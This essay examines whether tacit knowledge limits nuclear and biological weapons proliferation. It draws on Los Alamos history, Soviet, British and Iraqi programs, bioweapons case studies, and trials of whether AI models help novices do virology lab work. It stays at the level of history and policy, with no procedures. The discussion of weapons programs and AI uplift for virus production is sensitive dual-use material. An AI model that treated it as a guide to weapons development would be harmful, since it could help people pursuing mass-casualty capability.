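When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, physicists already understood the principle of an atomic bomb well enough for Robert Serber to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the laboratory's job would be easy once somebody else had produced the plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, had guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems.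 The first plans had room for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000.

Part of this growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. But the scientists had also thought some difficult practical jobs would be simple. They expected to buy one major component from the army or navy and had to design it themselves. They hired an entomologist and other biologists, who were used to handling very small samples. When the theorists' work on one problem in fluid dynamics became too formal to be much help, Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor with immense experience of the subject, supplied most of the simple physical intuitions they needed. The laboratory had been planned like a university physics department, but it became a large engineering organisation in which most people had narrow tasks.

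All this shows that nuclear physics wasn't enough to build a bomb, but the missing knowledge may not have been tacit. Some of it consisted of facts that nobody had yet measured. In 1944, for instance, scientists discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from their earlier samples, and they had to abandon a design. Much of the rest could have been explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers had and physicists didn't. MacKenzie and Spinardi think the historical record suggests that tacit knowledge was needed, but they concede that historians of Los Alamos had not been asking whether it was.

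### What the designers could not put in a textbook

Their interviews relate more directly to tacit knowledge. Between 1989 and 1991 they spoke to nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and at Livermore in California. The interviewers had no security clearance and asked only about the design process.

By then designers worked largely with computer programs of between 100,000 and a million lines, which they called codes. The codes didn't capture all of the designers' skill. Designers said the codes were approximations that left out some of the physics. They adjusted the codes to fit the results of nuclear tests, and thought a prediction pretty good if the energy of the explosion came within 25% of it. Sometimes a code gave the right answer and the designers didn't know why.

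Weapons designers also relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One designer tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Estimates of the number of experienced US designers in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to about seventy.

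No designer exercised this judgement alone. Younger designers took their computer results to older colleagues who had been through tests, and other designers extensively reviewed every design before it went into production. Factories also relied on designers' judgement. When a component was nicked or scratched, the factory sent a report to the laboratory, where a designer decided whether the damage mattered. Livermore designers handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. According to an account quoted by MacKenzie and Spinardi, production documents had never been exact enough to ensure replication, and workers learned to work around the gaps.

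Many of these people had a reason to say that judgement can't survive without nuclear tests, because the claim is also an argument against a test ban, which would threaten designers' jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi noticed this and looked for people with different interests. Neither the minority at the laboratories who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes, denied that judgement mattered. That is a fair answer, though all of them worked in the same few laboratories and could have picked up the same view of the craft from one another.

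The interviews are also limited because most of the designers had spent their careers on highly refined weapons, in which a small change could spoil the result. Simpler, heavier weapons tolerate more error, so a country building its first bomb may need less judgement than Livermore did.

### Copying the bomb from documents

If good documents were enough, a country that had them and could get the nuclear material should have found building a weapon straightforward. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for the programs we know most about.

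| Country | Program began | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen bomb test | Further years taken | Early contact with experienced designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 | No |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 1967 | 3 | No |

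The Soviet Union took four years to copy the American plutonium bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to build the original, even though it had excellent documents and Stalin gave the work enormous priority. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos as part of the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of it. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, saw this material in the second half of 1945. His team had already begun its own design but decided that a copy would be safer.

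Khariton later wrote that Soviet scientists and engineers had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. When he asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. His scientists had more trouble with production than with physics, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer arrived to take charge of production. These production problems are stronger evidence that the stolen papers were not enough than the repeated calculations are, since a team working from stolen papers would probably have wanted to check the calculations anyway.

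More than twenty members of the British wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, in many of its divisions. They had left their written records behind, so some of them compiled a manual from memory, hoping to duplicate the bomb without repeating the laborious American work. Fuchs, whose spying nobody had yet discovered, was especially helpful because he remembered so much and had secretly taken papers with him.

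In November 1944 British planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment, covering reactors as well as weapons, to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the program employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but they knew much less about how to make the parts. Their knowledge of how to work with plutonium metal, for example, was sketchy.

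The British took a year longer than the Soviet team to build a bomb, which might seem surprising if tacit knowledge passes through personal contact. This was partly because Britain had less to spend on producing nuclear material and other parts of the state were slow to release skilled staff. The British also deliberately changed the design because they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon.

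The gaps in the veterans' knowledge suggest a further reason, though this is an inference. One person could know how to build an entire TEA laser and teach a visitor to do it. Nobody at Los Alamos had known how to make the whole bomb, so twenty people could bring home knowledge of only the parts they had worked on.

The dates in the table also include the time each country spent producing uranium or plutonium, which usually took far more people and money than design. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long it takes to design a nuclear weapon. Livermore's record is a better guide to design time, because the laboratory could draw on the American stock of material. It opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's documents, but bad feeling between the laboratories made it hard for their staff to work together. Its first two tests, in 1953, both failed, one so badly that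 the tower holding the device was still standing afterward. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), published in a CIA journal, calls Livermore an excellent example of how hard it is to build nuclear weapons, even with equal access to secrets. Livermore is a weaker example of failed copying, because it deliberately chose not to copy Los Alamos and was trying new materials. The first tests by foreign programs all seem to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi accept as evidence against a strong version of their view. Documents did not save these programs much time, but teams that worked slowly and carefully succeeded at the first attempt, in most cases without ever meeting an experienced designer.

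### Buying what others had made

Pakistan may have had even more written guidance. According to American officials, China gave it the detailed design of a successfully tested bomb, yet Pakistan still took several years to master the technology. One official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis adds that, if news reports are right, China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and that this did little to speed up Pakistan's progress. If so, a shortage of material can't explain the whole delay. But the program was secret, and most of the evidence comes from officials and reporters in other countries.

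A country might also not need to learn a skill if somebody has packaged it by building it into a ready-made tool, as the Canadian firms did with the TEA laser. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine and learn to operate it. By the 1990s a weapons program could likewise buy computers, software and precision equipment that the first programs had to build or do without.

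Iraq tried this on a large scale, and international inspectors examined the results in detail after the 1991 Gulf War. The government gave the program high priority and a great deal of money. Its staff searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained useful computer programs, and bought specialised equipment from companies in Europe, America and Japan. After roughly fifteen years they had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but no final design and no weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote the judgement that the program's weak point was its "lack of skilled personnel".

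This was not a clean test either, because an Israeli air raid in 1981 wrecked the reactor from which Iraq may have hoped to get plutonium, and forced it onto a harder route to nuclear material. Other governments also intercepted some of its purchases. But with the equipment that did arrive, Iraq still needed skilled people to produce the material and design the weapon.

Equipment and plans can leave out necessary knowledge, as a small failure in Iran shows. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers had everything they needed to make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but found that many of them shattered. Technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and the engineers eventually learned that traces of sweat were enough to unbalance the machines. This looks like what Collins calls unrecognized knowledge or mismatched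 salience, though Carrigan doesn't use those terms. The engineers solved the problem by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and probably a few weeks.

### Knowing that it can be done

MacKenzie and Spinardi gave several reasons not to exaggerate their conclusion. An important one is that people building a bomb learn from earlier programs about the "hardness" of the task, meaning how difficult it is and whether it is possible. The Soviet government kept its wartime bomb project small until the Americans showed in 1945 that a bomb would work, and then committed itself completely. Britain's test in 1952 helped persuade the French that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build a bomb, and China's test in 1964 similarly encouraged developing countries.

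Followers also learned which parts of the work they could skip. The Americans had pursued several approaches at once because they couldn't tell which would succeed, whereas the Soviet team could concentrate on one. This knowledge would survive almost any gap in practice. It is hard to imagine people forgetting that nuclear weapons are possible, so anyone who had to reinvent them would have an advantage the first inventors lacked.

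Three of the four countries that followed the United States to the hydrogen bomb moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were also more confident that explicit knowledge was enough for this step than for building an atomic bomb. Tacit knowledge may therefore matter most to a country building its first atomic bomb.

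Related industries are another source of skill. People who run nuclear power stations learn to handle nuclear materials, and people in conventional weapons work and mining learn about explosives. They would all still have their jobs if nuclear weapons work stopped completely. South Africa's cooperation with other countries on nuclear power didn't directly help its weapons program, but it made the country's engineers and technicians more competent.

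Carrigan found that most successful weapons programs got their skills in much this way. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their expertise abroad, and paid for programs to keep them at home. The feared mass departure to hostile states did not happen. Countries that built weapons had almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own young scientists to foreign laboratories, often for training in nuclear energy, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Several British laser builders had learned similarly, through fellowships and student placements. In both cases the learners were already competent and stayed long enough to learn things they would not have known to ask about.

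MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out an easier route. Every program they could document had aimed at a substantial arsenal. A group that wanted only one crude weapon might need far less skill, though nobody is known to have tried to build one. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, had argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained the nuclear material could build such a weapon. He later co-authored a more cautious analysis that gave greater weight to practical experience.

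### Three physicists and the open literature

Livermore had tested part of the question thirty years earlier. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes how the laboratory asked a few young physicists in 1964 to design a credible nuclear weapon from public sources. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because American analysts were wondering which country would be the next, or *n*th, to get the bomb. David Dobson and David Pipkorn had just finished their doctorates and had no background in weapons. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They finished a design by the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work.

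To avoid giving hints, the organisers let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give anything away. But the physicists still had some expert help. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), when they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous weapons designers worked out the result and sent it back. A real country would have had to build the apparatus and run many of those tests itself, and a badly run test could have misled it.

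After their last briefing at Livermore, an experienced designer named James Frank told the physicists that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thought this too vague to prove much. Censors had removed most of the official report. In what remained of its critique, the laboratory said that its calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that their confidence was unwarranted. Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence the design was a success.

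Documents the National Security Archive has since published weaken his conclusion. In one, Frank tells officials that the experiment succeeded. Another, a State Department notice, calls the design workable. Censors still withhold the reasons for these verdicts, so outsiders can't check them. The design would probably have worked in some form, but nobody outside the government knows how well.

Even if the experiment was a complete success, most of MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument would still hold. The physicists designed a weapon on paper and assumed that their imaginary country had the laboratories, explosives plants and workshops to make it. The Soviet and British teams had their worst trouble in those places. The experiment comes close to confirming Oppenheimer's guess that about half a dozen people could solve the theoretical problems, but it can't support the conclusion in Nautilus that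 scientific know-how was not what held countries back.

The three were also unusually able. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not, and said these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. He also said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would think understanding is much harder to transfer. Dobson said the group's big advantage over the wartime scientists was that "we knew it could work".

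### What happened when testing stopped

The United States has twice stopped testing its nuclear weapons. The first halt, which began in 1958 and lasted three years, shows some of what happens to judgement without practice. People who had been at the laboratories told MacKenzie and Spinardi that staff came to use and trust computer programs more, especially as senior colleagues left. Young people "really believe them if the old timers have left", one said. After testing resumed, a test showed that designers had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. Staff had lost some of their sense of when to distrust the programs, though the programs themselves had not got worse.

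The later halt in testing began in 1992. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes how Congress, worried about losing expertise, ordered several inquiries. From 1993 the government required the laboratories to stay ready to conduct an underground test within two to three years. They held exercises, kept staff at the test site and maintained a list of retired people to call on. But in 2021 a study from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the teams had dispersed, first-hand knowledge had faded and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. It cited John C. Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, who thought the whole process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

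That is very close to what MacKenzie and Spinardi meant by uninvention, and it took about one generation. But it applies only to full-scale testing, which is one of the laboratories' many activities. The Department of Energy estimated in 2017 that it could carry out a simple test in six to ten months with waivers from the usual procedures, and that a test for a new type of weapon would take five years. How much skill the laboratories have lost therefore depends on the kind of test.

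Some of the lost skill may lie in coordinating specialists. Ritchie cites Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force, who counted fifteen specialties that an underground nuclear test has to integrate and thought the United States no longer had the expertise to do so. If he is right, a laboratory could keep experts in all fifteen and still be unable to run a test. The British veterans of Los Alamos had a similar problem, since each knew part of the work but none had run the whole project. By inference, a team testing an AI model could have the same problem on a smaller scale if its virologist and its scaffold builder were both excellent but had never learned to use each other's results.

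The laboratories, however, replaced testing with a large program of simulation and experiment to maintain the existing weapons. Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke described this in 2012 as repair, according to Ritchie. The government rebuilt facilities, reorganised the laboratories around modelling, and spent huge sums to keep the warheads in essentially the same state. So the United States hasn't had the kind of gap that MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined. It has paid thousands of people to keep working on nuclear weapons, and nobody can infer from their experience what knowledge would survive if they all stopped.

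Ritchie, who wants to show that disarmament could last, accepts that any state determined to rebuild its weapons regardless of time and cost would probably succeed. Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop countries starting from nothing, though they are likely to fail more often at first, spend more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction in a machine. After a long halt, rebuilding an arsenal would take so much effort that other governments might detect it before it was finished.

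## Why did bioweapons programs with money and documents still struggle?

The governments and groups known to have tried to make biological weapons mostly got poor results for their money. Many officials have nonetheless concluded that the weapons are easy to make, because governments can't restrict access to the materials as they can restrict uranium and plutonium to slow a nuclear program. The organisms occur in nature, and drug companies use much of the same equipment. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) attributes the poor results to intangible factors, meaning the way a program organises and manages its work and the social setting in which its scientists share what they know.

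She expanded the argument into a book with the same title in 2014. Its main evidence is interviews between 2008 and 2012 in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan with technicians and managers, as well as scientists, who had worked on the American and Soviet programs. She also drew on archives and published histories, and took much of her account of tacit knowledge from Collins.

The interviewees described long apprenticeships. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described a Soviet institute that opened in the 1970s with some of the country's best virologists. They took about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced people from another weapons facility. American veterans, who had nobody to learn from, thought they had needed about two decades. These are recollections of events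 long past, but five years is close to the time a new nuclear weapons designer took to become useful.

She thinks biology makes the problem worse because living organisms behave unpredictably and differ from one another. Skill with one organism doesn't carry over well to the next, so a group that fails and switches to one that looks easier to work with has to start learning again.

### Five programs compared

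In *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), one of the reviewers, Alexander Montgomery, wished the book had a table comparing the five programs it covers. She replied that a table might oversimplify the factors because they interact in such complex ways. The table below is a simplification that combines her findings and cost estimates with those of Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, who interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists and visited sixteen of their facilities.

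| Program | Length and cost | Management | Continuity of staff | Secrecy and contact between teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years, $35 billion | Central planning and political interference; some directors shielded their staff | Purges killed many early researchers | Strict compartments, with few links between stages of work |
| United States | 27 years, $700 million | About a dozen agencies shared decisions; low priority | Repeated reorganisations and stop-and-go projects | Scientists talked freely, but coordination between stages was poor |
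| Iraq | About 20 years, over $80 million in the last five | Violent political interference | Loyalists replaced competent scientists | Heavy secrecy; leaders pushed staff to skip stages |
| South Africa | 12 years, over $30 million | The director had a free hand and used it for personal gain | Loyalty mattered more than expertise in appointments | Covert |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years, about $10 million | The cult's leaders set unrealistic goals and punished failure | Novices, who lost ground when they had to move site | Hidden from the police |

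The biological program of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, failed at every stage. Iraq's program built bombs that would have destroyed most of the agent they carried, and South Africa's produced only poisons for assassinations. The United States and the Soviet Union built and tested weapons, but their armed forces were dissatisfied with them. The Soviet program was at its largest in its last twenty years, yet in that time it did not produce the new generation of weapons it set out to develop.

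The American program suggests that secrecy alone doesn't explain why bioweapons programs struggled. *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015), the Arms Control Association's review of the book, reports that American scientists could discuss their work with colleagues at other military laboratories, in allied countries, at universities and in private companies. They were still frustrated because the military could not agree on what the weapons were for. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley added that the program lacked anyone like General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project and kept its scientists and its political sponsors informed about each other. Without such a person, funding was unsteady, and projects stopped and started.

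South Africa's program counts just as much against the view that scientists do well when politicians leave them alone. Nobody interfered with the program's director, Wouter Basson, and he used his freedom to enrich himself. At one point a dentist with no relevant expertise ran one of the facilities.

### How secrecy harms the people inside

A covert program can't send its staff to conferences or hire foreign experts openly. Secrecy also stops its own members from learning from one another. Smithson describes how new recruits to the Soviet program were told not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, which they found odd, since scientists normally learn a great deal from shop talk. The program had four levels of clearance. Scientists at the second level were told that their work was purely defensive, and they learned that it was for attack only when they reached the third. Few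 people knew about all the work in their own institute.

A scientist in such a program may run into a problem that somebody down the corridor solved last year. She can't ask for help because she doesn't know this colleague exists. The colleague doesn't know that anyone needs the answer, and may not realise that the finding was important. Collins's laser builders were often unaware of one another by accident, but the Soviet authorities deliberately avoided links between teams, and then had great difficulty moving work from the laboratory to production.

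Security officers usually try to limit this damage by giving people what they need to know. That can work for explicit knowledge, because an officer can read a document and decide who needs it. But where an expert and a learner have mismatched salience, neither of them knows what the learner needs, so the officer can't know either. This is an inference from Collins's categories, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doesn't put it in these terms. But it explains why she thinks covert programs suffer more than open ones with the same documents.

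Secrecy also affects who gets hired and what they report. Leaders of a covert program want people who won't defect, and the most loyal candidate is often not the most competent. An incompetent manager then has a reason to keep his work even more secret. Soviet scientists have said that colleagues falsified results to avoid punishment, which was easier when fewer people could see the work.

A program can be closed to outsiders and still be fairly open inside. Montgomery credits Robert Oppenheimer with running wartime Los Alamos this way, by minimizing bureaucracy and bringing together people from different parts of the laboratory. So the damage comes mainly from barriers between colleagues. A secret program can reduce these barriers, but any spy or defector would then know much more.

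Some of what a team learns belongs to no single member. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls this communal knowledge. She at first approved of the Western payments that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in their old workplaces, but later decided that they had been a mistake at some institutes, because the important knowledge there was communal. The payments kept whole teams together, often working on the same organisms as before, and so preserved the skill that governments wanted to fade. She has tried to estimate how quickly such skill fades when a team breaks up, but found that it depends too much on the setting to give a figure.

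### What threat assessments leave out

Kathleen Vogel, her closest collaborator, has studied why governments overlook all this. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Vogel argued that a "technological frame" directs analysts' attention to technical factors and away from the people and organisations that have to make the technology work. An analyst can count machines and publications, but finding out from a distance whether the people who own the machines can use them is much harder.

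Vogel studied a New York laboratory that had synthesised a virus in the early 2000s. The work depended on a preparation step that biologists learn as students and that nobody keeps secret, but in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's retelling to Hear This Idea, some members of the laboratory were much better at it than others. A postdoctoral researcher came from Belgium to learn it, and after about a year he could do it reliably enough to be useful. When he went home he couldn't repeat it, and his colleagues suspected a difference in the water.

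This goes further than anything in Collins's studies, where a physicist who had learned to measure sapphire in Glasgow could repeat the measurement at Stanford. The Belgian visitor had personal contact, plenty of time and a willing teacher. But if the water was to blame, he didn't fail for lack of a skill that the New Yorkers had. They didn't know why their own method worked either, and it sometimes failed for them too, so they kept their materials and suppliers the same.

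Published articles leave out most of this work. Philip Egert, another reviewer, mentions a controversial eight-page article on a flu virus in *Science*. It followed ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team, and it could not have taught a reader everything the team had learned.

Experts can overlook their own skill too. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said of course they could. She then asked him to go through the whole process. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and he finally conceded that it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists responded the same way. An interviewer who keeps asking about difficulties will probably hear about some, so the second answer has some bias. But the first was a quick impression from someone who no longer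 noticed how much he knew, and officials have usually heard that kind of answer.

### Other explanations for failure

This account is open to several objections. All five programs disappointed someone, and without a clear success for comparison, it is hard to show which of their many faults mattered. Jacques Hymans, who also took part in Eden and colleagues' roundtable, complained that the book never says plainly what would count as success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley pointed to a footnote that defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. The United States and the Soviet Union both succeeded by that definition, so a shortage of expertise delayed them and raised their costs but did not stop them.

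Hymans also worried that she had judged the programs by military standards. In 1979 a Soviet facility accidentally released anthrax, and he thought tens of thousands of people might have died if the wind had been blowing toward the town. She replied that an accident isn't a weapon and that the Soviet scientists were still developing the agent. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer him, because a program can fall well short of military requirements and still be extremely dangerous.

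Both Hymans and Montgomery asked how the Soviet program achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as she says. Hymans suggested that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because its scientists could avoid Moscow's attention, while those in Iraq's small program could not hide from Saddam Hussein. She answered that a few capable directors had protected their institutes, but what they learned didn't spread to other institutes. She also noted that by the 1960s the Soviet program had achieved only about as much as the American one, despite a twenty-year head start.

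Much of the failure had little to do with tacit knowledge. Trofim Lysenko, a favourite of Stalin's who rejected genetics, set back Soviet biology for decades. Aum Shinrikyo's staff had no training in the relevant biology, so they lacked explicit knowledge that any good university could have taught them. Iraq had trained scientists, but in the wrong specialities. The historical cases are strong evidence that people and organisation matter more than equipment, but weaker evidence that the programs lacked knowledge that nobody could have written down.

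These programs are also old, and a modern one could buy machines and services that none of them had. Dennis thought the DNA-copying machine had one laboratory skill built into it, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is less impressed. A former student of hers found that the machine automates only the changes of temperature, and that people still have to work out what has gone wrong when it fails. Both can be right, because the machine has removed the need for unusual dexterity, but its users still need enough experience to tell a faulty result from a good one.

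### Can a language model put the skill into words?

The most direct challenge comes from Brent and McKelvey (2025). In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND, they argued that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. They talked with three AI models from 2024 and concluded that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. They did not test whether a beginner could follow that guidance.

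Their argument depends partly on how they define tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, explains that they treat knowledge as tacit only while nobody can easily put it into words. They then divide laboratory skill into separate capabilities and argue that a model could give spoken or written guidance on each. Polanyi would have objected that the learner still needs the knack of combining them.

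They also cite Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who built a large bomb in 2011 with no scientific training, using information from the internet. They consider his work more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory. Breivik shows that a determined person can manage without a teacher. But his own notes describe repeated problems that he had to solve as he went along, so he seems to have taught himself the practical skill rather than done without it. He is also a single case, and choosing him because he succeeded biases the evidence, just as studying only failed programs biases it in the other direction.

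Other sources disagree about whether AI systems can provide tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that they can provide some kinds, and Harvard's Belfer Center takes a similar view. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that laboratory skills include muscle memory and sense memory, which people get from hands-on mentorship, not reading.

They may not all mean the same thing by "tacit knowledge". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge and troubleshooting". Its questions are obscure to outsiders, and a person might have to track down a paper's author or try the procedure to learn the answers. Every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among biologists with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. But anything a multiple-choice question can test has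 already been put into words. In Collins's terms, the test covers concealed knowledge and mismatched salience, and a model could get every question right without being able to teach anyone how much pressure to use.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI helps novices do biology. The study recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks, which together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.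 Their only training was in safety and, for four hours beforehand, in how to use AI models. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had expected about 40% with AI and 19% without. With only nine successes, the trial had little chance of detecting even a sizeable benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time.

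The secondary results lean in AI's favour. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, against 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

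The cell task results also count against the view that tacit knowledge is a high barrier. Biologists usually learn the task from a mentor, so the researchers had expected beginners to find it hard. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet taught themselves to do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that people can learn some ostensive knowledge from video, without personal contact. Chatbots working mainly in text were less suited to teaching it.

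Other failures came from a lack of explicit knowledge rather than hands-on skill. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, and the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. A better model could fix this even if tacit skill remained a problem. The trial used models from mid-2025, with two newer ones arriving in its last weeks, and AI has improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

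The trial also did not test the difficulties that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers most important. Participants did not have to coordinate with colleagues or hide their work. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, sent samples to a commercial service that returned results within a day, and never had to combine their separate tasks into one project.

More recent evidence hasn't settled the dispute. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 beginners answered written questions and wrote programs, so it can't show whether AI helps people with lab work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, still presents both controlled studies that found little added capability and Brent and McKelvey's argument that such assessments understate the risk.

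The participants' lack of skill at getting help from the models may partly explain the Boston result. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and those who used the models most did no better at the cell task than those who used them least. Beginners may also not have known what to ask or when an answer was wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more prompting expertise than a four-hour course can give. If so, the trial partly measured how well participants could elicit help from the models, as well as whether AI can pass on laboratory skill.

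## Is tacit knowledge impossible to write down, or only not yet written?

Laser builders, weapons designers and Soviet microbiologists all relied on knowledge that their documents left out, but that doesn't show it couldn't have been written down. Perhaps a longer manual would have spared the Glasgow physicists months of failure. If so, an AI developer could help outside testers in much the same way by writing down more of what its staff know. But if some skills can't be written down, testers will need something else, such as time with the developer's staff.

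### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the dispute its usual terms by distinguishing knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He was attacking what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that knowing how is a matter of knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his arguments and the replies to them.

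Ryle's most famous argument is that acting intelligently can't always require thinking of a relevant truth first, because thinking of a truth is also something people do well or badly. A chess player may recall a sound maxim that doesn't suit the position. If she had to think of a truth about picking maxims before she could pick one intelligently, she would have to think of another truth before that one, and so on, and she would never move a piece.

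Ryle also adapted a story from Lewis Carroll. A student understands the premises of an argument and its conclusion, but can't see that the conclusion follows. His teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The student accepts this as one more truth but still can't see that the conclusion follows, and further statements of the same sort don't help. According to Ryle, the student lacks the ability to draw the inference, which isn't an extra piece of information.

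Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, someone knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that she could swim that way. Part of their argument is that "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where her piano is", and knowing where a piano is requires knowing a fact that answers a question. As for the regress, Carl Ginet had pointed out in 1975 that people act on facts without thinking of them. Someone leaving a room turns the knob and pushes because she knows that this opens the door, though she may never think about it.

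Stanley and Williamson's view faces a counterexample. An instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner that she could swim that way too. The learner now knows the fact that their view requires, but she still can't swim. They answer that she knows it by observation, whereas a swimmer grasps it under a "practical mode of presentation". Critics complain that this is obscure, or that it is just know-how under another name. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, argued that they gave no reason to take their proposal seriously. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, cited Henry M., an amnesic patient who could acquire and keep new know-how but not new knowledge of facts. If know-how were knowledge of facts, he should have been unable to acquire either. A defender could answer that he had learned facts he couldn't report, but such facts look even less like something he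 could write down.

This dispute therefore matters less to someone writing a manual than to a philosopher. Even if swimmers do know a special kind of fact, nobody can convey it to a learner in a sentence, so she still has to practice in the water.

Carlotta Pavese, who defends Stanley and Williamson's side, makes a suggestion that is more useful to the manual's author. She compares a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task down into operations the system can already perform. By extension, instructions work for a reader who can already carry out each step and combine them. "Hang the crystal from a lightly greased thread" would have been enough for Checkhov, but of little use to the Glasgow physicists in 1998. So whether someone can write a skill down depends partly on who will read it.

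### What it costs to write things down

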